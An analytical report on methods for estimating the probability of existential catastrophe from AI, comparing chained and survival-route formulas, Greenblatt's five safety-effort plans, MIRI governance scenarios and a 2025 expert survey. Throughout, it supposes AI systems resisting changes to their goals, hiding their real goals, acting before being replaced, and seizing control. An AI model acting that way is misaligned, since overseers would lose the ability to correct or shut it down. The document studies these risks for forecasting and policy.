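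- **p₃** is the probability, given a takeover, that the AI's goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity from the start.
- **p₄** is the probability, given a takeover by an AI with good goals, that the AI is not corrigible. A corrigible AI, in their sense, corrects its goals as it learns more and doesn't lose them as it improves itself.

Growiec and Prettner define takeover more broadly than most authors. Their definition includes cases where people willingly hand over decisions to AI to cut costs or keep up with competitors. A takeover can end well if the AI is aligned and corrigible, but they assume that every other takeover ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment. They also assume that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover, so their formula omits catastrophes that people cause with AI. They acknowledge that the full risk is higher.

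The second half of the formula covers an AI that starts out well and goes wrong later. In one example, an aligned AI produces such rapid growth that it severely damages the climate. People then want to change course, but the AI resists any change to its existing goals.

As far as Growiec and Prettner know, nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately, so they use made-up values that reproduce well-known totals. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 19%, and setting them to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 20%. Although these totals are nearly equal, alignment research that guaranteed good goals at the start (p₃ = 0) would lower the first to 12.5% and the second only to 15%.

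The values in the next table are also illustrative. They do not come from Growiec and Prettner or from any survey, and only the differences between the rows matter.

| Trajectory | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Misaligned from the start | Goes wrong later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety effort | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 24.0% | 7.2% | **31%** |
| Leading-lab slowdown | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 16.8% | 9.4% | **26%** |
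| Global coordination | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.8% | 5.8% | **11%** |

The slowdown lowers p₃, the chance of misalignment at the start. Growiec and Prettner count short timelines and racing among the reasons alignment is hard, since both leave researchers little time, and a slowdown gives them more. The slowdown doesn't change p₂, because competition continues outside the leading companies, and a firm or army that keeps slow human decision-makers in charge still risks losing to one that doesn't.

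Global coordination can lower p₂ because it lets all competitors keep people in charge at the same time. It also lowers p₃ further than the slowdown does because it provides more time. Most of the improvement in this example comes from p₂. Halving p₂ alone would reduce the 31% to 16%, while lowering p₃ alone to 0.2 would reduce it only to 21%.

The low value of p₂ is also the assumption Growiec and Prettner would be most likely to dispute. They think keeping people in charge would mean giving up so much growth that somebody would eventually defect. A p₂ of 0.3 therefore depends on governments keeping the agreement for the whole period.

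The slowdown lowers p₃ by 30% but the total by only 16%. Some of the AI systems that would have been misaligned from the start now begin with good goals and go wrong later, which raises that column from 7.2% to 9.4%. Holding p₄ at 0.3 may be too pessimistic, because alignment research would probably help with corrigibility too. With p₄ at 0.2, the slowdown total would be 23%.

An agreement could also lower p₁ by delaying transformative AI until after the chosen period. With p₁ at 0.4, the total probability under coordination would be about 5%, though some of that reduction would come from postponing the risk rather than removing it.

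### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and list the ways humanity could escape destruction. They find four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
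- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect it and shut it down.

Call the chances of success t, b, a and o, each on the assumption that everything above it in the list has failed. Humanity survives if any of the four succeeds, and AI destroys it only if all four fail:

P(survival) = t + (1 − t)·b + (1 − t)(1 − b)·a + (1 − t)(1 − b)(1 − a)·o

P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − b)(1 − a)(1 − o)

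A collective ban is the second term of the sum. Coordination makes other steps less likely in Growiec and Prettner's formula, but here it is a separate way to survive.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate results for several imaginary forecasters. The last column below shows each result divided by (1 − b), which is the risk given that no ban comes about.

| Imaginary forecaster | t | b | a | o | Doom | Doom without a ban |
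|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% | 27% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% | 68% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% | 73% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ only by a factor of nine on each route. For someone who gives every route between 5% and 25%, doom comes out between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

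Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, which is more modest than most of these rows. If a reader is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will save humanity, that leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, the reader must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would then work. They think the obstacles to each make such confidence hard to justify.

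They note that for choosing a safety strategy, the probability of doom given that strategy may be more useful than the overall probability. The last column partly provides this. For example, the believer in a ban has an overall probability below 50% only because of the 30% chance of a ban.

Their ban is much stricter than most proposals for global coordination, since it has to protect humanity for thousands of years. An agreement that lapsed after ten years would not count as a cultural plateau, but it might leave researchers better prepared, which would raise the chances that alignment and oversight succeed. If the moderate optimist gave up on a permanent ban but thought such an agreement would raise both chances from 50% to 70%, the risk would fall from 12.5% to 4.5%.

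The long horizon also explains why Cappelen and colleagues trust oversight so little, since a 0.1% chance of failure each year adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. Their 5% is therefore a different estimate from Carlsmith's 5%, which only covers the period up to 2070. The two estimates also count different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues include a drastic, lasting fall in population, but not a world where AI holds political control and people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

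### The number of steps

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a common objection to long chains that comes from Yudkowsky. People hesitate to call anything 95% or 99% likely, for fear of seeming overconfident. If they give each of ten steps 90%, the total is only 35%, and adding more steps can push it as low as anyone likes. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* adds that the result can be persuasive because people tend to find middling probabilities reasonable, so no single step looks wrong.

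Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who went through the stages of the 2016 Republican primaries and gave Donald Trump far too low a chance of the nomination. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver probably judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, when he should have imagined how he would see Trump after a run of victories. The example illustrates the mistake well, but one famous failure can't show how often forecasters make it or how large the error usually is.

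Carlsmith knew of the objection and restated his argument in three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He also reversed the premises to estimate the chances of things going well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. As he says himself, these checks are weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. His stronger reply is that some events do need many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can easily forget that.

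A chain also leaves out any catastrophe that happens without one of its steps. For example, AI systems that somebody built out of curiosity might seize power even if developers had no strong incentive to build them. Carlsmith therefore calls his total a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two for such cases.

Omitting a survival route has the opposite effect and makes the risk estimate too high. If the moderate optimist added a fifth route with a 20% chance of success, the estimated risk would drop from 6.25% to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few scenarios that don't fit their list well, such as several misaligned AI systems keeping one another in check. They leave readers to add a term for other survival scenarios, but doubt that it would be enough to support the strong optimist's position.

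Here, the same reluctance to give high probabilities raises the estimated risk. Someone who finds every route to survival speculative, and gives none of them more than 30%, ends up with at least a 24% chance of doom. Cappelen and colleagues present their method as a way to shift the burden of proof onto people who doubt the risk. That is a fair challenge to sceptics, but shifting the burden of proof can also change the estimate.

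### Steps that fail together

Correlation is a more serious problem than the number of steps. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, and people find it hard to revise their whole view of the world for a hypothetical. For instance, if alignment turns out to be very hard, developers will struggle to give AI good goals, and they will probably also struggle to detect bad ones.

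The moderate optimist's 6.25% is too low if alignment and oversight tend to fail together. For example, there might be an even chance that alignment is hard or easy, with alignment and oversight each failing 80% of the time if it is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. Each still has a 50% chance of failing overall, as in the original estimate. But both fail in 64% of the hard cases and 4% of the easy ones, which averages to 34%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying 50% by 50%. With the plateaus unchanged, the risk is 8.5%. The original estimate gave oversight a 50% chance of failing after alignment had already failed, but the correct figure here is 68%, because alignment's failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

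If a single cause determined whether all four routes succeeded or failed, the risk would be 50%, eight times the original estimate. Nobody thinks the routes are that closely linked, but Cappelen and colleagues say that survival depends partly on whether the routes' weaknesses are independent. Their 50% figures are round numbers chosen without modeling a common cause.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures that cause one another from failures that share a cause. They also show why correlation matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary losses. Expected losses from different sources can be added even when the sources are correlated, provided that each estimate already allows for how they interact. But the chance that several severe failures happen together depends on the correlation, and in a survival list, doom occurs only when such failures happen together.

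Growiec and Prettner's formula has a correlation of this kind between takeover and misalignment. They expect some takeovers to happen because people hand over control and others because AI seizes it, and a misaligned AI has more reason to seize it. Suppose half of all transformative AI would be misaligned with no added safety effort, and that misaligned AI takes over 80% of the time and aligned AI 40% of the time. The overall chance of a takeover is still 0.6, as in the table above. But two-thirds of the takeovers involve misaligned AI, so p₃ should be 0.67 and the total risk is 37%, not 31%. If a slowdown reduced the misaligned share from 50% to 35%, the risk would fall by eight percentage points, to 29%. The fall in the table is only five points because it doesn't count the takeovers that better alignment would prevent.

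Some correlations make catastrophe less likely. If alignment is hard, there may be more accidents, which Cappelen and colleagues think could lead to a ban. A ban would then be most likely in the worlds that most need one. Carlsmith similarly expects alarming failures to lead to stricter rules, unless AI improves too quickly for people to react. But successful oversight could also prevent a ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040.

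A forecaster can deal with a known common cause by working through the whole chain twice, once assuming that alignment is hard and once that it is easy, and then averaging the two totals. This would also show more clearly what a slowdown can do. If an extra year lowers the average chance of misalignment from 0.5 to 0.35, it could be helping moderately in both cases, or it could be solving the problem completely if alignment is easy (from 0.2 to 0) and barely helping if it is hard (from 0.8 to 0.7). The human response is another common cause because it affects almost every step, so some forecasters first divide possible futures by how people respond and then estimate the risk within each group.

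## Dividing the future by how much safety effort is made

How much time developers get for safety work depends largely on whether people with power want them to have it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) divides possible futures on this basis into five levels, from strong international cooperation (Plan A) to almost no effort (Plan E). Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover in Plan A and 75% in Plan E.

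### Five levels of political will

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Developers in several countries, under an agreement |
| B | The US government secures a lead for safety work | 1–3 years | American developers, with government support |
| C | The leading AI company will spend its own lead | 2–9 months | The leading company |
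| D | Very little, even inside the company | No delay that the safety team controls | A small team with limited computing power |
| E | Almost none | None | Almost nobody |

In Plan A, countries invest heavily in safety for about ten years while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control. In Plan B, the time for safety work comes from a lead that the US government secures, and in Plan C it comes from one company's lead over its rivals.

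A few months is probably too short for people to solve alignment themselves, so the company in Plan C aims for an early *handoff*. At the handoff, AI systems take over the strategic decisions and nearly all the work of developing their successors and keeping them aligned. Greenblatt accepts that a handoff this quick may be "janky".

The safety team in Plan D lacks support from its company's leaders. It uses its share of computing power to have the company's AI systems do safety research, and prepares for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. *Ten people on the inside*, a forum post about safety staff in this position, recommends developing techniques now that will work on a low budget. It also considers a case where the leading company is careless and the companies behind it are more responsible. Those companies should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leading company could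 adopt, since its systems are the bigger danger. In Plan E, hardly anyone would use such research, and the most useful job is to build political will.

Each plan assumes both a level of will and a sensible use of it. The forum post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a later version of Plan C, in which the company has a lead of 1–12 months. Its leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover, but would still lean towards going ahead. The roadmap is a recommendation, and its authors expect companies to behave much less reasonably in practice. A company could have the lead and the will that Plan C requires and still waste the time, in which case an estimate of the risk under Plan C would be too low.

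### From five risks to one total

An overall estimate also needs a probability for each level. In the example below, only the 7% and the 75% are Greenblatt's. The weights are invented, and the three middle risks are evenly spaced between his two figures, 17 percentage points apart.

| Plan | Weight | Takeover risk | Weight × risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
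| B | 15% | 24% | 3.60% | 4.30% |
| C | 25% | 41% | 10.25% | 14.55% |
| D | 35% | 58% | 20.30% | 34.85% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% | **46.10%** |

The probability assigned to Plan A is within the 5–20% range that Kokotajlo and his co-authors give for a US–China agreement. Plans C and D contribute two-thirds of the 46%, while Plan A contributes less than one percentage point.

Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, which doubles Plan A's chance, lowers the total risk to 41%. Moving them to Plan C instead lowers it only to 44%. If companies disbanded their safety teams and the ten points moved from Plan D to Plan E, the total risk would rise to 48%.

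The total depends heavily on the assumption of equal steps. If a little effort helps a great deal and more effort adds less, the risks for B, C and D might be 15%, 25% and 40%, which gives a total of 34% with the same weights. If only a long delay helps much, the risks might be 40%, 55% and 65%, and the total would be 54%. Greenblatt's two end figures fit either pattern.

The two patterns also favour different policies. If a little effort helps a lot, moving from Plan E to Plan D cuts the risk by 35 percentage points, while moving from Plan B to Plan A cuts it by only 8. If only a long delay helps, the same moves cut it by 10 and 33 points. The AI 2040 roadmap somewhat supports this more pessimistic pattern, since it calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of its version of Plan C. That wording suggests a risk of around half, though it is too loose to give an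 exact figure.

A future can be hard to assign to a single level because it can move between levels. The roadmap advises a company in Plan C to use AI labor to make Plans A and B more likely, for instance by developing technology to verify an international agreement or by showing governments the dangers. If this works, a future that starts in Plan C ends in Plan A. A forecaster needs a rule for such cases, such as counting the highest level the world reaches before any AI system could take over.

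### How the plans match the three trajectories

Plan A is a form of global coordination, with about the same length of delay as *AI 2040*. Plan C is a leading-lab slowdown.

Plans D and E both count as no added safety effort. Plan D is closer to a world where developers do no more than they do now, and Plan E is one where they do almost nothing. Large AI companies already employ safety teams, so anyone who quotes 75% as the risk of continuing as now is using the estimate for Plan E, a worse world. With the invented weights above, the average risk across D and E is (20.30 + 11.25) / 50, or 63%.

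The AI Futures Project also uses 75% as the risk of full-speed development in its example. This only weakly supports Greenblatt's figure, because the roadmap for *AI 2040* uses his plans, so the two sets of estimates are unlikely to be independent.

Plan B is hard to classify because, like any pacing that one government imposes, it falls between a leading-lab slowdown and global coordination. It is not even clearly separate from Plan C, because the roadmap also applies Plan C to a government that regulates AI companies as strictly as it can without losing to China, if that government is unwilling to sabotage Chinese development. Counting Plan B as part of the leading-lab slowdown would give that trajectory a 35% risk in the example, compared with 41% for Plan C alone.

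### Why Greenblatt favours work on the middle levels

Plan A has by far the lowest risk, yet Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. He considers both how likely each level is and how much risk there is to remove. In the example, perfect safety research for Plan A would lower the overall risk by only 0.7 percentage points, because Plan A is unlikely and already fairly safe. Research that cut the risk in Plan D by a tenth would lower the overall risk by 2 points.

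Plan E has the highest risk, but safety research helps only if someone applies it. Greenblatt stresses the role of AI company employees and leaders because they can apply it in Plans C and D.

However, making Plan A more likely is a different goal from making it better. Each percentage point of probability that shifts from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by about half a point. A campaign for an international agreement would therefore have to raise the chance of an agreement by four points, from 10% to 14%, to match research that cuts the risk in Plan D by a tenth. Whether that is harder than the research is a political judgment that the risk estimates can't settle. Someone who thought a campaign could double the chance of an agreement should prefer the campaign.

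### Sorting futures by who controls AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four scenarios that differ in who controls AI development. It rates each scenario on four dangers, using words rather than numbers. One danger is lock-in, which means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

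| Scenario | Who controls development | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries acting together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | AI companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Each country, limited by its rivals' threats | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

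The *off switch* is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Barnett and Scher want governments to build it before there is enough support for the Halt. They rate lock-in under the Halt as "Mid" and acknowledge that a government could use the same infrastructure for authoritarian ends.

In the US National Project, the US government races to build superintelligence before any other country and tries to use it to control AI development worldwide. Tight security keeps the technology away from terrorists, so the danger of misuse is low. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control as likely as under Light-Touch, because they expect a superintelligence built in a race to be misaligned whoever builds it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares Light-Touch to the situation in April 2026 and describes it as slightly less likely than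 the National Project to lead to war or lock-in.

Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back because rivals might attack their data centers or interfere with their models. This is stable only if each country can see what the others are building and stop it in time. MIRI adds that countries might still build advanced AI for economic reasons, and that some of those systems could be capable enough to escape control.

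The US government has a large role in both Greenblatt's Plan B and the US National Project, but it uses the American lead for safety work in Plan B and to win in the National Project. Who controls AI development is therefore a poor guide to how much safety effort anyone makes. Greenblatt's scale has no obvious place for Threat of Sabotage, where fear of rivals could delay AI for years even if nobody cared about alignment. It also leaves out war and lock-in, which matter a great deal to anyone choosing between a national project and an agreement.

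Because the ratings are words, readers can't average them or weigh a "Low" on misuse against a "High" on war. The "Low" for loss of control under the Halt applies only if countries manage to implement it. Barnett and Scher call the Halt difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", because they leave open how development would eventually resume.

Much like Greenblatt, they decide what to work on by considering how likely each scenario is and how much their work in it would reduce the risk. They come to the opposite conclusion because they don't expect work on the other scenarios to reduce the risk substantially. Their conclusion depends heavily on this expectation. Under the invented weights, if safety research could cut the risk in Plan D by only a hundredth, it would lower the total risk by 0.2 points, and a campaign could achieve the same reduction by raising the chance of an agreement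 from 10% to 10.4%.

### Risk given a slowdown and the effect of a slowdown

The weighted sum estimates how risky the future is. It doesn't show what would happen if someone caused a slowdown, because slowdowns are more likely in some kinds of world than in others.

Of 100 hypothetical futures, 50 have competent institutions and 50 have careless ones. Without a slowdown, the risk of catastrophe is 30% in the competent futures and 60% in the careless ones. A slowdown lowers the risk by ten percentage points in either kind of future. Competent institutions are more likely to choose a slowdown, so it happens in 40 of the competent futures and 10 of the careless ones.

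Of the 50 futures with a slowdown, 40 have a risk of 20% and 10 have a risk of 50%. The expected number of catastrophes is 8 + 5 = 13, so the risk given a slowdown is 26%. Of the 50 futures without one, 10 have a risk of 30% and 40 have a risk of 60%. That gives 3 + 24 = 27 expected catastrophes, or a risk of 54%. The slowdown itself accounts for only 10 of the 28 percentage points between the two groups, and the rest comes from competence, so comparing the groups makes the slowdown look nearly three times as effective as it is.

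Now suppose institutions are equally good in every future, but AI is more dangerous in some than in others. Without a slowdown, the risk is 30% in the 50 futures where alignment is fairly easy and 60% in the 50 where it is hard. People slow down mostly when they see that alignment is hard, so they do it in 40 of the hard futures and 10 of the easy ones. A slowdown still lowers the risk by ten percentage points in both groups.

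| Where slowdowns mostly happen | Risk given a slowdown | Risk given none | Apparent effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where institutions are competent | 26% | 54% | 28 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Where alignment is hard | 44% | 36% | 8 points higher | 10 points lower |

In the second case the slowdown seems to raise the risk, for the same reason that hospital patients are on average sicker than other people. To find the real effect, a forecaster has to compare futures of the same kind and then average over all 100. The risk is 35% if there is a slowdown in every future (half of 20% plus half of 50%) and 45% if there is a slowdown in none, a difference of ten points in both cases.

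Clear warnings can raise or lower the conditional estimate. MIRI suggests that an AI disaster might persuade countries to halt development. Futures with a halt would be safer than average if the disaster exposed a fault that developers could then fix, but more dangerous if it happened because AI systems were already hard to control.

The effect of a slowdown can also depend on how it comes about. MIRI thinks a halt would carry a greater danger of authoritarian lock-in if it followed a US National Project, because one country would already have a decisive advantage. If countries built the off switch together, MIRI expects that danger to be fairly low. An estimate of risk under a halt is therefore an average over halts that came about in different ways.

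Greenblatt's estimates have the same difficulty. A world that can sustain strong international cooperation for ten years is probably competent in other ways, and some of the gap between 7% and 75% must come from that. But countries might cooperate this closely only because the danger was unusually obvious. The competence effect seems likelier to be the larger one when cooperation is this strong, since fear alone rarely keeps an agreement going for a decade, but this is a guess.

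A campaign for an agreement would mostly change the outcome in futures where support was already almost sufficient. An agreement that barely passed might be weaker than the typical Plan A and carry more than a 7% risk. In that case, each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by less than the half point estimated earlier.

### The case against one number

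Yudkowsky objects to the whole practice of exchanging p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post, reproduces his five reasons:

- A useful estimate has to be conditional on what people do.
- People who give the same number may have completely different ideas about how AI works.
- The numbers are very rough, and forcing intuitions into that form may distort a person's thinking.
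- Most people have no training in giving well-calibrated probabilities.
- In practice the number works like an astrological sign, a badge that makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an off switch and Halt, which comes close to such an answer.

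Estimates like Greenblatt's address the first objection, at least in form. They also partly address the second, because comparing two people's figures for each plan can show what they disagree about. They don't help untrained forecasters, who would have to produce five risks and five weights instead of one number.

Several replies to the post find problems with Yudkowsky's alternative too. It isn't clear whose policy he means, since a UN treaty, American regulation and the habits of a few leading researchers are very different. Several policies might be enough together, even if none would be enough alone. His question also treats prevention as all or nothing, when any real policy leaves some risk. Some people would be satisfied with a policy that reduced the chance of extinction to 10% and others would be horrified, but they wouldn't discover this disagreement unless they gave numbers.

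Another commenter defends estimating risk conditional on both the facts about misalignment and the strategy people use against it, and uses these estimates to decide whether to work on futures like Plan A or futures like Plan D. Such estimates also reduce the problem in the hard-alignment example above. If someone estimates the risk under hard alignment with and without a slowdown, alignment is hard in both cases, so the difference between the estimates is closer to the slowdown's real effect. Differences in competence could still distort the comparison.

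According to another reply, a probability summarizes someone's thoughts as a concluding sentence summarizes an essay, so calculating with probabilities, as in this section's tables, makes no more sense than rearranging the sentence's grammar. This is a good reason not to treat 46.10% as accurate to two decimal places, but calculation can still expose contradictions. For example, someone who gives Plan E a 15% chance and accepts a 75% risk under it is committed to an overall risk of at least 11%, and can't consistently put the total at 5%.

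Conditional estimates can mislead because people repeat the number and drop the condition. The post suggests separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques and conditions, from the overall risk. One commenter replies that developers will use different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, and that readers will mistake the conditional estimate for a forecast of the current trajectory.

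## Risk if no safety effort is added

Published estimates for this trajectory run from a few percent to near certainty. The disagreement is partly about AI itself and partly about how much safety work "no added effort" already includes.

### What an unchanged trajectory includes in late 2026

The baseline here is the safety work that companies were doing at the end of 2026, plus the laws and commitments adopted by then, even if some take effect later. Existing rules count because developers who change nothing still have to follow them. The baseline excludes bills that no legislature has passed.

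Company policies are the easiest part of this baseline to weaken. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Forecasters who assume that companies will keep their present policies may already be too optimistic.

Laws are harder to drop. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

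Other states have done less. A Utah bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements.

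The federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The White House accord of September has four layers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, outside auditors check both, and a board committee reviews the audits and makes sure problems are fixed.

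On 3 December the signatories agreed to deadlines of the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Most estimates published in 2026 therefore came too early to use any results from these audits.

More rules may follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. A House bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting is already being revised. But a forecaster who lowers the estimate because they expect such laws is no longer estimating the risk with no added safety effort.

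Most of the existing measures require disclosure, monitoring or audits, and none requires developers to show that a system is safe before building it. They probably do more to prevent misuse and careless deployment than to prevent harm from a system whose faults nobody knows how to detect.

### The MIT survey of catastrophes by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is one of the few surveys to cover this trajectory explicitly. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had 34 to 163 raters.

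For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once for each of two scenarios. Under business as usual, organizations and governments continue what they are doing and add no measures specific to AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

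| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

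These are not estimates of existential catastrophe, because they also count much smaller harms. A million deaths, about one person in 8,000, would be enough, and so would a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths. Someone could therefore accept every figure in the table and still think AI could never cause extinction. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

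Some news coverage, including NDTV's, has turned the result into one overall 10% chance, a number the experts never gave. If their averages are right, 10% is also too low, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be smaller than the 21.5% chance of the most likely one. The risks are far from independent, since an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would belong in both of the top two categories. A total therefore can't be calculated as if they were independent, which would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe for eighteen risks of 10% each. The researchers warn against combining the figures, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), so the study doesn't support an overall total.

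The difference between the two columns is more useful. The same experts judged both scenarios, so the gap can't come from mitigations happening mostly in safer worlds, which is a problem for simple comparisons of futures with and without a slowdown. On average, they thought modest measures would remove between a third and a half of the risk in most of these rows. However, the scenario descriptions were only a sentence long, so experts may have imagined quite different measures.

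The sample may have raised the estimates, because some experts nominated themselves and people may worry most about the risks they specialize in. The baseline is also a year old. Some measures adopted in 2026 would have counted as mitigations when the experts answered, so the current trajectory probably lies between the two columns, closer to the first.

### Four assumptions behind the estimates

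Estimates of existential catastrophe depend heavily on whether people think ordinary training gives AI systems dangerous goals. People with high estimates think that training rewards good behavior without controlling the motive behind it, so a system might pass every test for reasons unrelated to human welfare. People with low estimates reply that today's language models are mostly friendly and understand human values well.

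In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, adds an argument for optimism from experiments on "emergent misalignment", which show that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in general. This suggests that models represent good and evil as broad directions, so training a model to be good in some respects may make it good in others. But a little bad training might spread just as widely, which should worry developers. Alexander expects training towards good to conflict with the training that makes AI agents pursue achievements, and he isn't sure which will have the stronger effect.

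The faster AI speeds up AI research, the less time people have to solve the alignment problem. Alexander compares when two systems might arrive: the least capable AI that could solve the problem, and the first AI that people could no longer stop if it wanted to eliminate them. If the first arrives well before the second, developers can run millions of copies of it on safety research. He gives a 25% chance that the second arrives within three years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs, and a 50% chance that it arrives within ten. People with high risk estimates tend to expect a much shorter gap, because each generation of AI would help build the next. People with low estimates expect a shortage of computing power or slow real-world experiments to hold progress back. Alexander thinks nobody knows how self-improvement will go, and it may be the assumption with the least evidence.

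Forecasters also disagree about how much safety work companies would do for purely commercial reasons. If companies did only that much, Alexander thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AI systems past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. At the current level of effort, he puts it at 20%. These estimates correspond to the two meanings of "no added effort" and imply that the safety work companies already do beyond commercial self-interest lowers that chance by 30 percentage points.

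Customers don't want to buy an AI system that lies or deletes files, so companies have a reason to fix those faults. Someone with a lower estimate might say this incentive is enough, but customers can punish only the faults they notice, and a system might hide its real goals. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down for safety bears the whole loss while everyone else shares the benefit.

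Alexander's 20% also covers fewer outcomes than the definition of existential catastrophe used here. If AI doesn't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that it, or something else on the way to superintelligence, will still permanently curtail humanity's potential. His examples include partly misaligned AI, AI loyal to an abhorrent regime, and a nuclear war. Including these outcomes raises the risk to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, at the current level of effort. With commercial incentives alone, it is 65% if the 30% stays the same. His estimates look moderate beside the 75% estimates mainly because they cover fewer outcomes.

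The remaining disagreement is about whether failures will show while people can still correct them. Alexander gives a 50% chance that a "warning shot" will come before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the Covid pandemic. People who give low estimates expect erratic systems to cause such a scare long before any system could take over. Even a rational AI might act early, despite poor odds, if it expected its developer to replace it soon. People who give high estimates reply that an AI able to take over would also be able to wait, and that it might become superintelligent inside a laboratory before anyone trusted it with anything important.

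A warning helps less on this trajectory, though. People may repair the particular fault, but if they respond with new laws or much more safety research, the scenario is no longer one with no added effort. The possibility of a useful warning should therefore lower an all-things-considered estimate more than this conditional one.

### The case for near-certain extinction

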